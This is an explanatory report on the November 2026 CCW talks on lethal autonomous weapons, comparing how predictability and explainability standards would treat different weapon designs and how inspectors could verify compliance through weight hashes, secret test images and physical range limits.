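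The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Early on 21 November, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The expert group will draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the UN secretary-general had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026.

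Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the others accepted a weaker verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. Russia led the opposition, while the United States was reluctant to accept a binding treaty but looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. The summary also reports that Britain, France, Germany and several other countries that develop such weapons preferred a non-binding agreement.

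Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the militaries whose legal reviews matter most.

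### Which designs a ban would exclude

The effect of a ban on unpredictable weapons depends heavily on whether people must predict only the weapon's effects or also explain how it chose each target:

| Design | People must anticipate and limit the effects | People must also explain each choice of target |
|---|---|---|
| Stored radar signals and written rules | Allowed where no civilian radar matches | Allowed in the same places |
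| Frozen classifier with written limits (hybrid) | Allowed in a narrow, well-tested domain | Depends on what counts as an explanation |
| One frozen network from image to firing (bottom-up) | Possible, but hard to justify | Probably excluded |
| Network that learns during the attack | Excluded unless something limits what it can learn | Excluded |

A weapon designed bottom-up could meet the first standard. A frozen network could do so, for example, if enough trials supported the claim that it attacked only warships in a closed area of sea. A rule-based weapon could fail the standard even if its code were perfectly readable. A radar-hunting drone, for instance, could have unpredictable effects if its user did not know which civilian radars were in the area.

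Whether a hybrid weapon meets the second standard depends on how much explanation the treaty requires. Its developers can explain that it attacked a vehicle because the classifier labelled the vehicle a tank and the rules allowed attacks on tanks, but they usually cannot explain why the classifier chose that label. Requiring this further explanation would exclude almost any autonomous weapon that recognises targets with a neural network.

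The best argument for requiring explanations is that they help people predict failures in untested conditions. But doctors use general anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown what they do. The comparison is imperfect because a weapon, unlike an anaesthetic, faces an enemy looking for ways to make it fail. Even so, requiring evidence of effects is more practical, because testers can gather it with present methods, while a complete explanation of a large network may not be possible.

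A ban limited to learning during an attack would be clear, but it would affect few known weapons and would not cover frozen networks that developers have barely tested.

### Checking compliance between states

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software requires an operator's approval to attack. The expert group's chair said the group's definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. A drone that could attack by itself would therefore meet the definition even if its owner always kept an operator in control. However, a software update could add that capability after an inspection.

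States are also unwilling to reveal their software. Turkey put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should require sharing source code or training data.

Inspectors could still check, without seeing the network, whether it had changed since its legal review. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight almost certainly produces a different string. A state could deposit the string for the reviewed version, and inspectors could later compare it with strings from randomly chosen munitions. If 5% of a large stockpile contained a different version, checking 59 munitions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

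The same method could help enforce a ban on learning after fielding. Inspectors would compare the strings before and after a test flight, and a difference would show that something had changed. A match would not rule out learning, because a weapon could adapt without changing its weights, for example by storing pictures of recent targets and comparing new vehicles with them. Inspectors would also have to read the munition's memory with their own equipment, since a dishonest state could program the munition to report the expected string.

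A matching string does not show how well the network performs, so inspectors could also bring secret test pictures and record only the labels the network assigns. An enemy could learn from the results which decoys work, so the state might agree only if a neutral body kept them secret and published just a pass or a fail.

Physical limits are easier to check because an inspector can measure them without seeing any code. If a drone flies at 20 metres per second and its battery lasts 30 minutes, it cannot travel more than 36 kilometres in still air, whatever its software does. This is a crude safeguard, however, because a circle with that radius covers about 4,000 square kilometres and could contain several towns.
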